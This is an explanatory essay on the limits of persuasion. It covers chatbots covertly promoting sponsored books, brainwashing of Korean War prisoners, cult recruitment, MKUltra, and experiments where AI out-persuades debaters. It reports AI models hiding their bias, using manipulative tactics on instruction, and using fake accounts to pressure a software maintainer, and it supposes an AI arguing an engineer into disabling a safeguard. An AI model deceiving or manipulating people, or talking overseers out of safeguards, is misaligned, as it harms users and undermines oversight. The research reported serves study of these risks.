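People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbot roughly tripled that rate, yet only 22% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias. When it also tried to hide what it was doing, 15% noticed. Hiding this made it less persuasive, as in the political experiment, but this time its effect was still large.

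The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given sampling error, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points or so, but most of the chatbot's influence would remain even then. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the people who saw labels took part a few weeks after those who didn't.

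The labels may have done so little partly because they didn't reveal the chatbot's most effective tactics. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the other books flatly or with caveats. A shopper can learn from a "Sponsored" label which book the chatbot is promoting, but not that the chatbot has made a better book sound dull.

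The stakes were also low. Most people probably had no firm view about which book they wanted, and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, because the researchers had chosen them at random. Someone could therefore notice and understand the label and still reasonably choose a sponsored book.

The participants' later decisions suggest that they hadn't learned everything they wanted to know from the labels. They could keep their book or take $1, and they made this choice before and after the researchers explained the experiment. After the explanation, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, including the one that had seen labels. Most of those who had first decided to keep their book still did so.

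### What the target needs to know

A label identifying a message's author seems even less useful than one that reveals a commercial motive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports research in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought an AI had written them. People who know that a machine wrote a message still don't know whether someone instructed it to mislead them.

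Teaching people how AI models come to be persuasive may work better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act as a language model in training, which included writing persuasive messages, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower with people who had done the role-play than with the control group. If it would otherwise have persuaded half of the people, that would reduce its success rate to about 37%. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost zero to about 65%.

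The tutorial may have made people more discerning about how much they gave. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group ($72 on average, compared with $63) but less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61). Too few people agreed to pay to be confident about this.

Awareness seems to protect people best against influence that depends on something they can discount once they recognise it, such as a fake expert, provided they also have a reason to resist and enough time to think. It helps less against a persuader with good arguments, or with bad ones that the target can't answer on the spot. A voter who knows that an AI was told to argue for denser housing still has to work out whether its claims about rents are true. That is much easier with another source of information, which some of the experiments ruled out.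 Salvi and colleagues asked their shoppers not to look the books up online, so even those who had read the warning had to rely on the chatbot and the shop for information about the alternatives.

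## Do long access and control of surroundings raise the success rate?

Manipulators who have long access to a target and control the target's surroundings can get compliance much more easily, but they change sincere beliefs far less often, and the new beliefs often fade once the target leaves. Most persuasion experiments lasted only minutes, and the participants then went back to their own friends and news sources. Captors can apply pressure for years, isolate people from anyone who might disagree, and control what information reaches them. Some religious groups have a reputation for doing much the same.

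Success can mean three different outcomes. Outward compliance is saying or doing what the persuader wants, sincere belief is agreeing with it, and lasting change is still agreeing after the pressure and isolation have ended. A prisoner who signs a false confession to get a blanket has complied, but may not have changed his mind.

### American prisoners in the Korean War

During the Korean War of 1950–53, some American prisoners made propaganda broadcasts for their captors or falsely confessed to germ warfare. The journalist Edward Hunter had recently introduced the word "brainwashing" into English, from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind. Many Americans feared that the Chinese Communists had discovered how to control people's thoughts.

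The official figures are less alarming. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955) reports that the enemy captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 4,428 survived. At most 192 of the survivors, or 1 in 23, could be charged with serious offences against their comrades or their country.

Minor collaboration was far more common. Global Dashboard quotes the psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners for the Army, as saying that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether. Most did things that seemed trivial to them but the Chinese could use. An Army study classified about 15% of the returned soldiers as having collaborated and 5% as having resisted, with the rest in between.

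Estimates of collaboration vary partly because the word can mean anything from informing on a friend to signing a peace petition. Time's *Collaboration in Korea* describes a book by the sociologist Albert Biderman, who accused military officials of releasing grossly exaggerated estimates to show that the Army needed more discipline. Biderman thought the prisoners had behaved about as well as prisoners in any other war.

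The most famous cases are the Americans who refused to go home. Korean War Online's *The Foundation of Freedom is the Courage of Ordinary People* reports that 23 refused at first, but two changed their minds, leaving 21, or about 1 in 200 survivors. They may not all have been converts. Some had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear punishment, and the Army did court-martial the two who changed their minds. Most of the 21 eventually returned to the United States.

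Far more prisoners refused to go home from the United Nations camps than from the Chinese ones. The United Nations held 22,604 Chinese and Korean prisoners who initially refused to return to Communist control, and only 628 of them later did. Their refusal does not prove brainwashing, because many of the Chinese prisoners had served in the army that the Communists defeated in China's civil war, and anti-Communist prisoners violently pressured others to refuse.

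### How the pressure worked

The captors usually started with a small request. They might get a prisoner to agree that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to read it to a discussion group or on the radio. A prisoner who had signed the list had less reason to refuse to read it out.

They also made it difficult for prisoners to support each other, for example by separating officers from their men and rewarding informers. Prisoners who couldn't trust each other couldn't easily organise resistance. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker conclude that this social control was effective but the political indoctrination was not. In most cases, prisoners who collaborated did not change their political beliefs.

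Chinese prisons put civilians under much more intense pressure. Schein and his co-authors interviewed 15 Americans who had experienced it, and supplemented their accounts with published reports. Some prisoners spent three to five years in these jails, and a few came out insisting that they really had been spies and that the Chinese had treated them well. There was no evidence that they had spied for the American government, and their treatment had been brutal.

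Much of the pressure came from cellmates, who were trying to prove that they had reformed. They criticised a newcomer for hours at a time and treated small lapses as signs of bad character, calling him selfish, for example, if he took up too much room while asleep. Most people can find something to feel guilty about under these conditions, and the authorities then offered confession as the way to deal with it.

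Giving in once could make it harder to resist later. One man confessed to working for an organisation he had invented, because he thought a confession would get him released. It didn't, and he was ashamed of having lied. He had thought of himself as someone who could hold out, and each further confession weakened that belief.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people after they had reached Hong Kong, described a similar process. The captors attacked a prisoner's sense of identity until he was close to collapse, then suddenly treated him more kindly. The relief made him eager to cooperate, and he gradually learned to describe his whole life in their terms. Lifton used the term "milieu control" for control over everything a person hears, reads and can safely say. Yet he judged that the programme had failed to win Westerners over to Communism.

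Schein and colleagues distinguished several patterns among the people they studied. The table leaves out a group whose main problems were psychological, such as confusion and tension.

| Pattern | During imprisonment | After release |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | Refused to confess | Unchanged, or more hostile to Communism |
| Compliance only | Confessed without accepting Communist views | Often much more hostile to Communism |
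| Temporary belief | Confessed and adopted pro-Communist views | Rejected them within a few weeks to a year |
| Lasting change | Confessed and adopted new moral and political standards | Kept at least some of these standards |

Very few people were in the first group, because almost everyone the Chinese released had made some sort of confession. The last two groups were also very small. Even the most strongly influenced people had not switched their basic loyalty to the Communists. They had become more critical of American society and more concerned about the poor, but were no further left than many Americans who had never been to prison.

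These 15 cases can't be used to estimate a conversion rate, because the researchers deliberately looked for prisoners who had been through the full process. The results also apply only to people who returned to a society that rejected Communism. Schein and colleagues thought there was ample evidence that the same methods had worked on parts of China's own population. Someone who stays among people who share a new belief and would punish doubt has far less opportunity to lose it.

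The prisoners knew that their captors wanted to change their minds. This knowledge did not prevent compliance, though it may have helped protect their beliefs. In Schein and colleagues' account, prisoners who had seen Communist forces act brutally were almost immune to persuasion because they no longer trusted anything the Communists said. Prisoners who could judge how far their captors would go also resisted better, since they might realise that they were more valuable alive.

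The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, which also discusses Lifton's work, similarly argues that Westerners were more vulnerable than they needed to be because they didn't know what to expect. Above all, they weren't prepared for earnest people who shared many of their professed ideals and condemned the Westerners' past actions and current opinions on moral grounds. The reviewer found no evidence that scientists had designed the methods. The Russians and Chinese had developed them through practice, and apparently had no better understanding than anyone else of why they worked.

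### Joining and leaving the Unification Church

New religious movements provide a better test of persuasion without imprisonment, because researchers can count the people who leave. The best figures are for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose members became known as "Moonies". In the 1970s, many parents and journalists believed its residential workshops could brainwash almost anyone.

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the research, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. A later book of hers, cited in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, puts these figures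 at 8% and just under 4%.

Of every 1,000 people who went to a workshop, about 80 to 100 joined for more than a week and about 40 were still members after two years. The rate is much lower if the count starts earlier, with visits to the movement's centres. Barker estimated that at most 1 in 1,000 people who visited a centre in 1979 was a member by the mid-1980s.

The joining rate was almost the same in the American workshops mentioned earlier, where the psychiatrist Marc Galanter found that 9% of 104 guests joined. *Psychological induction into the large-group* reports that the 29% who stayed on after the first two days already felt closer to the group, and accepted more of its beliefs, than those who left. Among those who stayed on, the people who eventually joined had about the same beliefs, and felt about as close to the group, as those who dropped out later, but they had weaker personal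 ties outside it.

About 31% of the people who continued after the first two days eventually joined (9 out of every 29), compared with 9% of everyone who attended. The most sceptical people had already left by then, so the rate among those remaining would have been higher even if the rest of the workshop had no effect. The difference therefore doesn't show that a longer workshop raises the success rate. Some of the eventual members might have joined after a single conversation.

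Self-selection also makes it hard to conclude that the workshops were weak. The 90% who didn't join may include many people who attended out of curiosity or for a free weekend, and a method could fail with them but still be very effective with lonely people looking for a cause. To measure the workshop's effect, researchers would have needed to randomly assign interested people to the workshop or to something else.

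Galanter's result suggests that isolation matters, although these recruits had become isolated before the workshop. Someone without a close family or a demanding job gives up less by joining, has fewer people to question the decision, and may gain friends, a home and a purpose all at once.

Spending years in a movement doesn't guarantee lasting belief either. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort born into the movement had left it. They had grown up among believers, with much more exposure than adult recruits, and their parents had strong reasons to pass on the faith.

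### The dispute over brainwashing

The debate became much more heated after November 1978, when more than 900 members of the People's Temple, an American religious group led by Jim Jones, died at their settlement in Guyana. Most took or were given cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that the group had rehearsed the suicide several times, but that some members may not have been willing. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and the adults killed the babies first.

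Jonestown is probably the strongest example of what control of surroundings can achieve. The members lived thousands of miles from home, depended on the settlement for food and shelter, and heard most of their news from Jones. But armed guards were present, so nobody can tell how many adults died for a sincere belief and how many saw no way out. Sociologists found that the People's Temple differed markedly from most other new religions, although the public often treated them as the same. In a 1979 survey in Washington that included a made-up cult, one in ten people claimed to have heard of it and more than a quarter disliked it.

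The psychologist Margaret Singer was the best-known defender of the idea that groups can use extreme psychological influence on ordinary people. In *The process of brainwashing*, she complains that Americans dismissed such influence as something that happened only abroad. One of her examples is Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary. He was a man of great faith and determination, but after his arrest in 1948 he falsely confessed and accused his colleagues.

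Mindszenty's confession is a strong example of compliance, but not of conversion. Before his arrest, he wrote a note declaring that any confession he made would be void. When the 1956 uprising freed him, he was still a determined opponent of Communism. He correctly predicted what his captors would do, which preserved his credibility but didn't prevent the confession.

Singer and others argued that groups such as the Unification Church used affection and gradual commitment instead of force, and that these could work even better. Critics replied that the original research in Chinese prisons was on people who were physically coerced, and that even there few prisoners changed their basic beliefs. According to *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, Barker found no evidence that the church had kidnapped, confined or coerced recruits, and its guests got enough sleep and ordinary food.

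The two sides also relied on different witnesses. Barker's 1986 review reports that supporters of the brainwashing theory tended to be psychologists or psychiatrists, and drew mainly on former members, especially people who had been through "deprogramming". This meant kidnapping members and holding them until they renounced the group. Former members who had left on their own were considerably less critical of their group. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, the sociologist Thomas Robbins objects that supporters treated hostile former members as completely reliable and current members as deluded, and stretched the word "coercion" to include recruiting vulnerable people.

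Deprogramming involved much more control over a person's surroundings than the workshops did, but its results were also unimpressive. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* cites its practitioners' claim of a 65% success rate. Since most Unification Church recruits left within two years, many of these people would probably have left without deprogramming. Barker reports that those who went back to the movement were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

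The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed a more careful version of the brainwashing theory. He argued that groups brainwash people mainly after they have joined, by making it emotionally very hard to leave, so low recruitment rates can't refute his version. Defenders of the theory also point out that persuading even 4% of weekend guests to become full-time members is remarkable when the commitment is so large.

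Most members did manage to leave, which is better evidence against Zablocki's version. Still, a committed minority may have stayed partly because the group had become their whole social world. Introvigne (2022) says in *Brainwashing* that most academics and courts have long rejected brainwashing theories. They had good reason to reject the idea of an irresistible technique, but isolation could still affect people who stay.

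### MKUltra

The CIA was worried about Communist brainwashing, so it looked for its own methods. From 1953, its secret MKUltra programme funded research on drugs, hypnosis, electric shock and other possible ways of controlling behaviour. The agency wanted ways to make people reveal secrets, confuse or discredit them, and perhaps get them to act against their will. Some of its researchers gave LSD to people without telling them.

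The programme included one of the most extreme attempts to change people by controlling their surroundings. At a psychiatric hospital in Montreal, Ewen Cameron kept patients asleep with drugs for days or weeks, gave them repeated electric shocks, and played them the same recorded messages many thousands of times. He hoped to erase harmful patterns of thought and replace them with better ones. Many patients suffered lasting memory loss, but Cameron never found a reliable way to put anything new in its place.

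In 1963, the CIA's inspector general reviewed MKUltra and criticised its tests on people who had not consented. The agency later stopped these tests. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran the programme, concluded in a 1972 memo that the methods' effects on individuals were too unpredictable to be useful in operations.

The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973. The lost files may have described a success, but Gottlieb had little reason to tell his colleagues that the work had failed if it hadn't. The surviving evidence suggests that it is much easier to make someone confused or helpless than to give them a particular new belief.

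### Controlling partners and chatbots

Coercive control in a relationship is a more common form of long access. An abusive partner may monitor someone's phone, take their wages, cut them off from friends and punish small acts of independence. England and Wales made this a crime in 2015. Victims can understand exactly what is happening and still comply because they are afraid, have no money or might lose their children.

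Research on coercive control mainly measures how common it is and the harm it causes, so it can't show how often controlling partners succeed. Studies that recruit victims through shelters or the police also miss people who left after the first warning signs. But these relationships show why awareness is a limited defence when the manipulator controls the victim's other options. For example, a woman may know that her husband is lying about her sister and still be unable to phone her sister to check.

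Chatbots can have access to someone for months, but they have much less control over that person's life than human manipulators can have. In the eight-week trial of covert political persuasion, the chatbot persuaded people far less than one open conversation did, though it seldom had a chance to argue. A companion chatbot that someone trusts and talks to every evening might do better.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied longer use in a 2025 trial, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The trial also didn't test whether the chatbot could change participants' beliefs. If heavy use does weaken people's other relationships, though, it could gradually leave them, like Galanter's recruits, with fewer people to question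 what they hear.

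## Do AI systems out-persuade the best human persuaders?

In text conversations with strangers, AI systems now change people's minds more than professional fundraisers and world-championship debaters do. They seem to do this mainly by making far more claims than a person has time to type, and whether the claims are true makes little difference. Most of the effect fades within months, and AI systems may not have the same advantage in speech or over persuaders the target already trusts.

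### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British public policy. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

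| Persuaders | Who they were | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from a survey website | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a British fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 laypeople who did best in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 world-championship debaters | 8.3 points |
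| Coached debaters | 43 of the debaters, after extra training | 9.7 points |
| AI | Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 13.9 points |

Suppose someone would have rated a policy 42 after the neutral chat. On average, a canvasser would raise that rating to about 49, an elite debater to about 50 and the AI to about 56. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

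The experts had good reasons to try hard and chances to prepare. Depending on the group, they could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters each practised on about five real participants before the first experiment. For the second, they got a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

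Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers also didn't ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Many probably worked it out, because the AI could write 300 words in under a second. Most were probably somewhat wary, since they could see that their partner was arguing for one side, but nobody had warned them about manipulation. If a warning roughly halved the AI's effect, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI would still move a warned person about as far as a canvasser moves an unwarned one.

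The AI's lead is recent. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of the time and had the sixth-best average score of the 21 competitors. Independent raters judged those debates, and winning them over isn't the same as changing an opponent's mind, so the results can't show exactly how much AI has improved since.

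### Why the AI did better

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. The AI could therefore make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation.

To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The limited models made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and their effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the level of the coached debaters. Participants also rated the limited models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Ratings of how much participants enjoyed the conversation or felt understood fell by only about half as much.

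The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, AI and humans did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

The experiment with limited models is strong evidence that length and speed matter. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the limits also shortened the messages and gave participants more time to think. Nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the length of the list as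 a sign of a strong case.

Some of the AI's speed advantage came from the rules, which barred human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner with prepared answers could make more claims per minute, though presumably still fewer than the AI.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Participants' sense of being well informed was linked about as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

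This suggests a practical defence, which is to ask the AI for its best argument and look that up before continuing. A person who can't check 37 claims may be able to check three. Slowing the AI to human speed removed about 30% of its effect, even though participants had no particular reason to use the extra time for checking.

### How much human skill added

Laypeople recruited from a survey website had more than half the persuasive effect of elite debaters. The debaters outperformed them by 3.6 points, and professional canvassers did so by only 2.2.

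Individuals within each group also differed little in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, counting the coached debaters separately before and after coaching, and none was as high as the AI's average. A typical debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so much of the variation in individual results was luck. The researchers used a statistical model to remove that luck and estimated that true skill within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. By that estimate, someone more persuasive than about 98% of their group would beat its average by only 1.4 points. The model showed no lasting differences among the elite debaters, though 18 conversations each may be too few to reveal small ones.

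If laypeople differ this little in talent, picking the best of them can't easily explain why the tournament winners did 2.5 points better than random laypeople. Practice and the prizes on offer may explain much of the gap. The debaters' improvement after coaching is also hard to interpret, because only 43 of them took part in that round, and they may have been the keenest.

Skill could matter more in other settings. Debaters train to impress judges with a speech, and canvassers learn to respond to someone's face and voice, neither of which was possible in a chat window. Still, these results give little support to the popular idea that great persuaders succeed through rapport. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

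### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations because, unlike agreeing with an argument, donating costs money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers.

The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points compared with the control group, while the AI raised them by 21.3. Each point is a penny of the bonus, so the average participant gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers should have been at their best with this cause, since their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

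The AI's estimated effect was three times the canvassers', but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 points. The AI also had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in an earlier study. Canvassers usually ask in person, where it is more awkward to refuse, and they ask for much more money. The firm's real donors had given about £36 each on average, and someone who gives 40p of an unexpected bonus might not give £36 of their own money.

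### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Those from the first three experiments had held their conversations five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The first column differs slightly from the earlier results because it covers only people who answered the second survey. The remaining human effect could easily be zero. The remaining AI effect was probably real but small, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the conversation.

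Some of the shift remained months later, which makes it less likely that people had changed their answers just to please the researchers, as they sometimes do in experiments. But the AI's advantage over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points, so a single conversation won't give anyone much lasting control over what people think. Repeated conversations might, although these experiments didn't test them.

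### Telling an AI to manipulate people

Most of this persuasion used arguments that people could inspect. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes this from manipulation. The distinction is less clear when an AI makes dozens of claims and nobody can tell which are false, but a model that is actively trying to manipulate someone could still be more dangerous.

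Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Some participants talked to one of two versions of the model, both with the same kind of covert goal, while a control group read one-sided information cards. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The other had instructions not to deceive people or make things up.

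The table shows how many people changed sides, counting only those who began on the other side.

| What participants changed their minds about | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Which fund to invest more in | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Which health supplement to prefer | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it simply argued for its goal. The instruction made no significant difference to how many people changed sides on policy or investments.

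Health was the exception, but the manipulative AI may have done better there partly because the other version was so poor. Participants found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful, perhaps because the model's safety training made it cautious about medical topics. The cards were also unusually effective, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI used them, and more likely to when it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to guilt after someone had already refused to change their mind. The counts of each tactic are also rough, because they were made by another AI model that often disagreed with human judges about borderline cases.

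Gemini had less influence over money. It increased the share of people who invested a small bonus in their chosen strategy from 52% to about 60%, but it did not significantly increase donations to political groups or payments for supplements. Claude did succeed in raising money for Save the Children, but its whole purpose was to get a donation. Gemini was arguing for a policy or a product, and participants learned about the payment only afterwards.

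The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI manipulates people better than a con artist would. Its participants also had little reason to be suspicious, since those in the investment and health studies believed they were trying out a new advice service. Outside such studies, an AI system may not have to rely on a single conversation. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

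### Arguing for the wrong answer

Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was persuaded or misled. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by using questions with known answers, such as which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size.

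In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with an "advisor". In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but not that the advisor was an AI or that it had been told which answer to defend. On the last question, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer.

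The first two experiments, with 251 students in total, ended with a question the student felt unsure about. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded them over 95% of the time. One that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% who might have switched by chance. When students didn't learn the correct answers, the two versions persuaded them 90% and 89% of the time.

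The third experiment was much harder for the AI. Each of the 420 students ended with a question they had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% confidence on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the students who had a conversation with it.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
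| Students didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, but students who got no feedback didn't become more cautious with an AI that had been consistently wrong. Much of the AI's influence came from its arguments, since a message that only stated the wrong answer convinced fewer than 20% of these students.

Feedback made students much more careful, but they could notice that an advisor was unreliable and still follow it. In the first experiment, students rated the AI that was always wrong only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most accepted its final answer. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

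Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy thinking hard were slightly more resistant.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Participants ended up with the answer that the AI was defending 83% of the time, compared with 65% for humans. These figures include many conversations in which the participant already agreed with the advisor. The last question, where the advisor always disagreed, gives a better idea of the difference:

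| Advisor's position on the last question | AI succeeded | Human succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78% | 65% |
| Wrong answer | 63% | 33% |

The human advisors were ordinary participants, and some knew very little about the questions. One tried to support a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. An expert would surely have done better. The human advisors seemed to struggle more than the AI when they had to defend a wrong answer, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

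In this experiment, 94% of the people who talked to the AI realised what it was, so its success didn't depend on passing as human.

These success rates are probably much higher than an AI would achieve on subjects people care about. Participants had no money at stake, and few people have strong opinions about billiard balls. Jones and colleagues also measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, when any effect would be strongest.

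A persuasive AI is at a disadvantage when the target can check the answer with quick arithmetic. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days would reach half its final size. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more to reach its full size on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of the conversations, compared with 4% of all AI conversations across the four experiments.

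### Were these really the best human persuaders?

Debaters and canvassers are skilled, but they may not be the most persuasive people. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a scale of persuasive ability that places ordinary professionals well below "peak" humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions.

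Nobody has compared people like these with an AI on the same task, and a fair comparison would be hard. Clinton presumably affected voters partly because he was a famous politician in the same room. Since the debaters in the experiments barely differed from each other, I doubt a famous persuader typing anonymously about British housing policy would do much better than they did.

The experiments also leave out much of what human persuaders normally rely on. Participants talked to strangers, but people often take advice from a friend or doctor because they already trust them. Speech could favour humans too, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Everyone had volunteered for a paid online study, so people who would refuse such a conversation might respond differently.

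Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and the results would be visible, but there is no evidence of this so far. Linch also thinks the advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory. The lack of evidence isn't conclusive, because campaigns rarely keep a control group and have little reason to publish what works. But there is reason to expect weaker results outside experiments, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, while a campaign has to find voters who will argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes without pay.

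## How far could a more intelligent persuader go?

Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI could become than today's systems, but the limit probably depends at least as much on the target and the situation as on the persuader's intelligence. A simple formula limits how often even a perfect persuader could win over a perfectly rational target. Real people make mistakes that the formula leaves out. Some of these mistakes make people harder to persuade, but at least one would let a persuader who controlled enough sources mislead them almost every time.

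### Persuading a judge who knows the method

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how often a persuader can succeed against a perfectly rational target who knows exactly how the persuader chose the evidence. A rational target here is one who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%.

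The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Suppose his tests point to guilt for all 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent ones, and clear the other 40. The judge knows that when a test points to guilt, it is correct half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the tests to get convictions.

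No other investigation can do better, because evidence can't change a rational person's beliefs on average. If the judge expected the evidence to raise her estimate of guilt on average, she should have raised it already. Her estimates over the 100 cases must therefore average 30%. Each conviction needs an estimate of at least 50%, and her other estimates can't fall below zero. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants, the average is at least 0.5*q*, so *q* can't exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

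The same reasoning works for any target. The persuader's maximum success rate is the target's starting belief divided by the certainty the target needs before acting:

| Starting belief | Acts when 50% sure | Acts when 90% sure | Acts when 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 30.3% |

These limits don't depend on the persuader's intelligence. Suppose an engineer thinks that 1% of an AI system's requests to switch off a safeguard are justified, and agrees only when at least 90% sure that a request is justified. If the engineer is rational and the 1% estimate is correct, the engineer will agree to at most 1.1% of the requests, however good the system's arguments are.

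This limit is an average over true and false claims. The prosecutor wins every case where the defendant is guilty, and someone with strong evidence for a surprising truth can persuade a rational sceptic every time. The limit also changes if the starting belief is wrong. If the judge thinks that 1% of defendants are guilty when 30% are, the prosecutor can get about 31% convicted rather than 2%.

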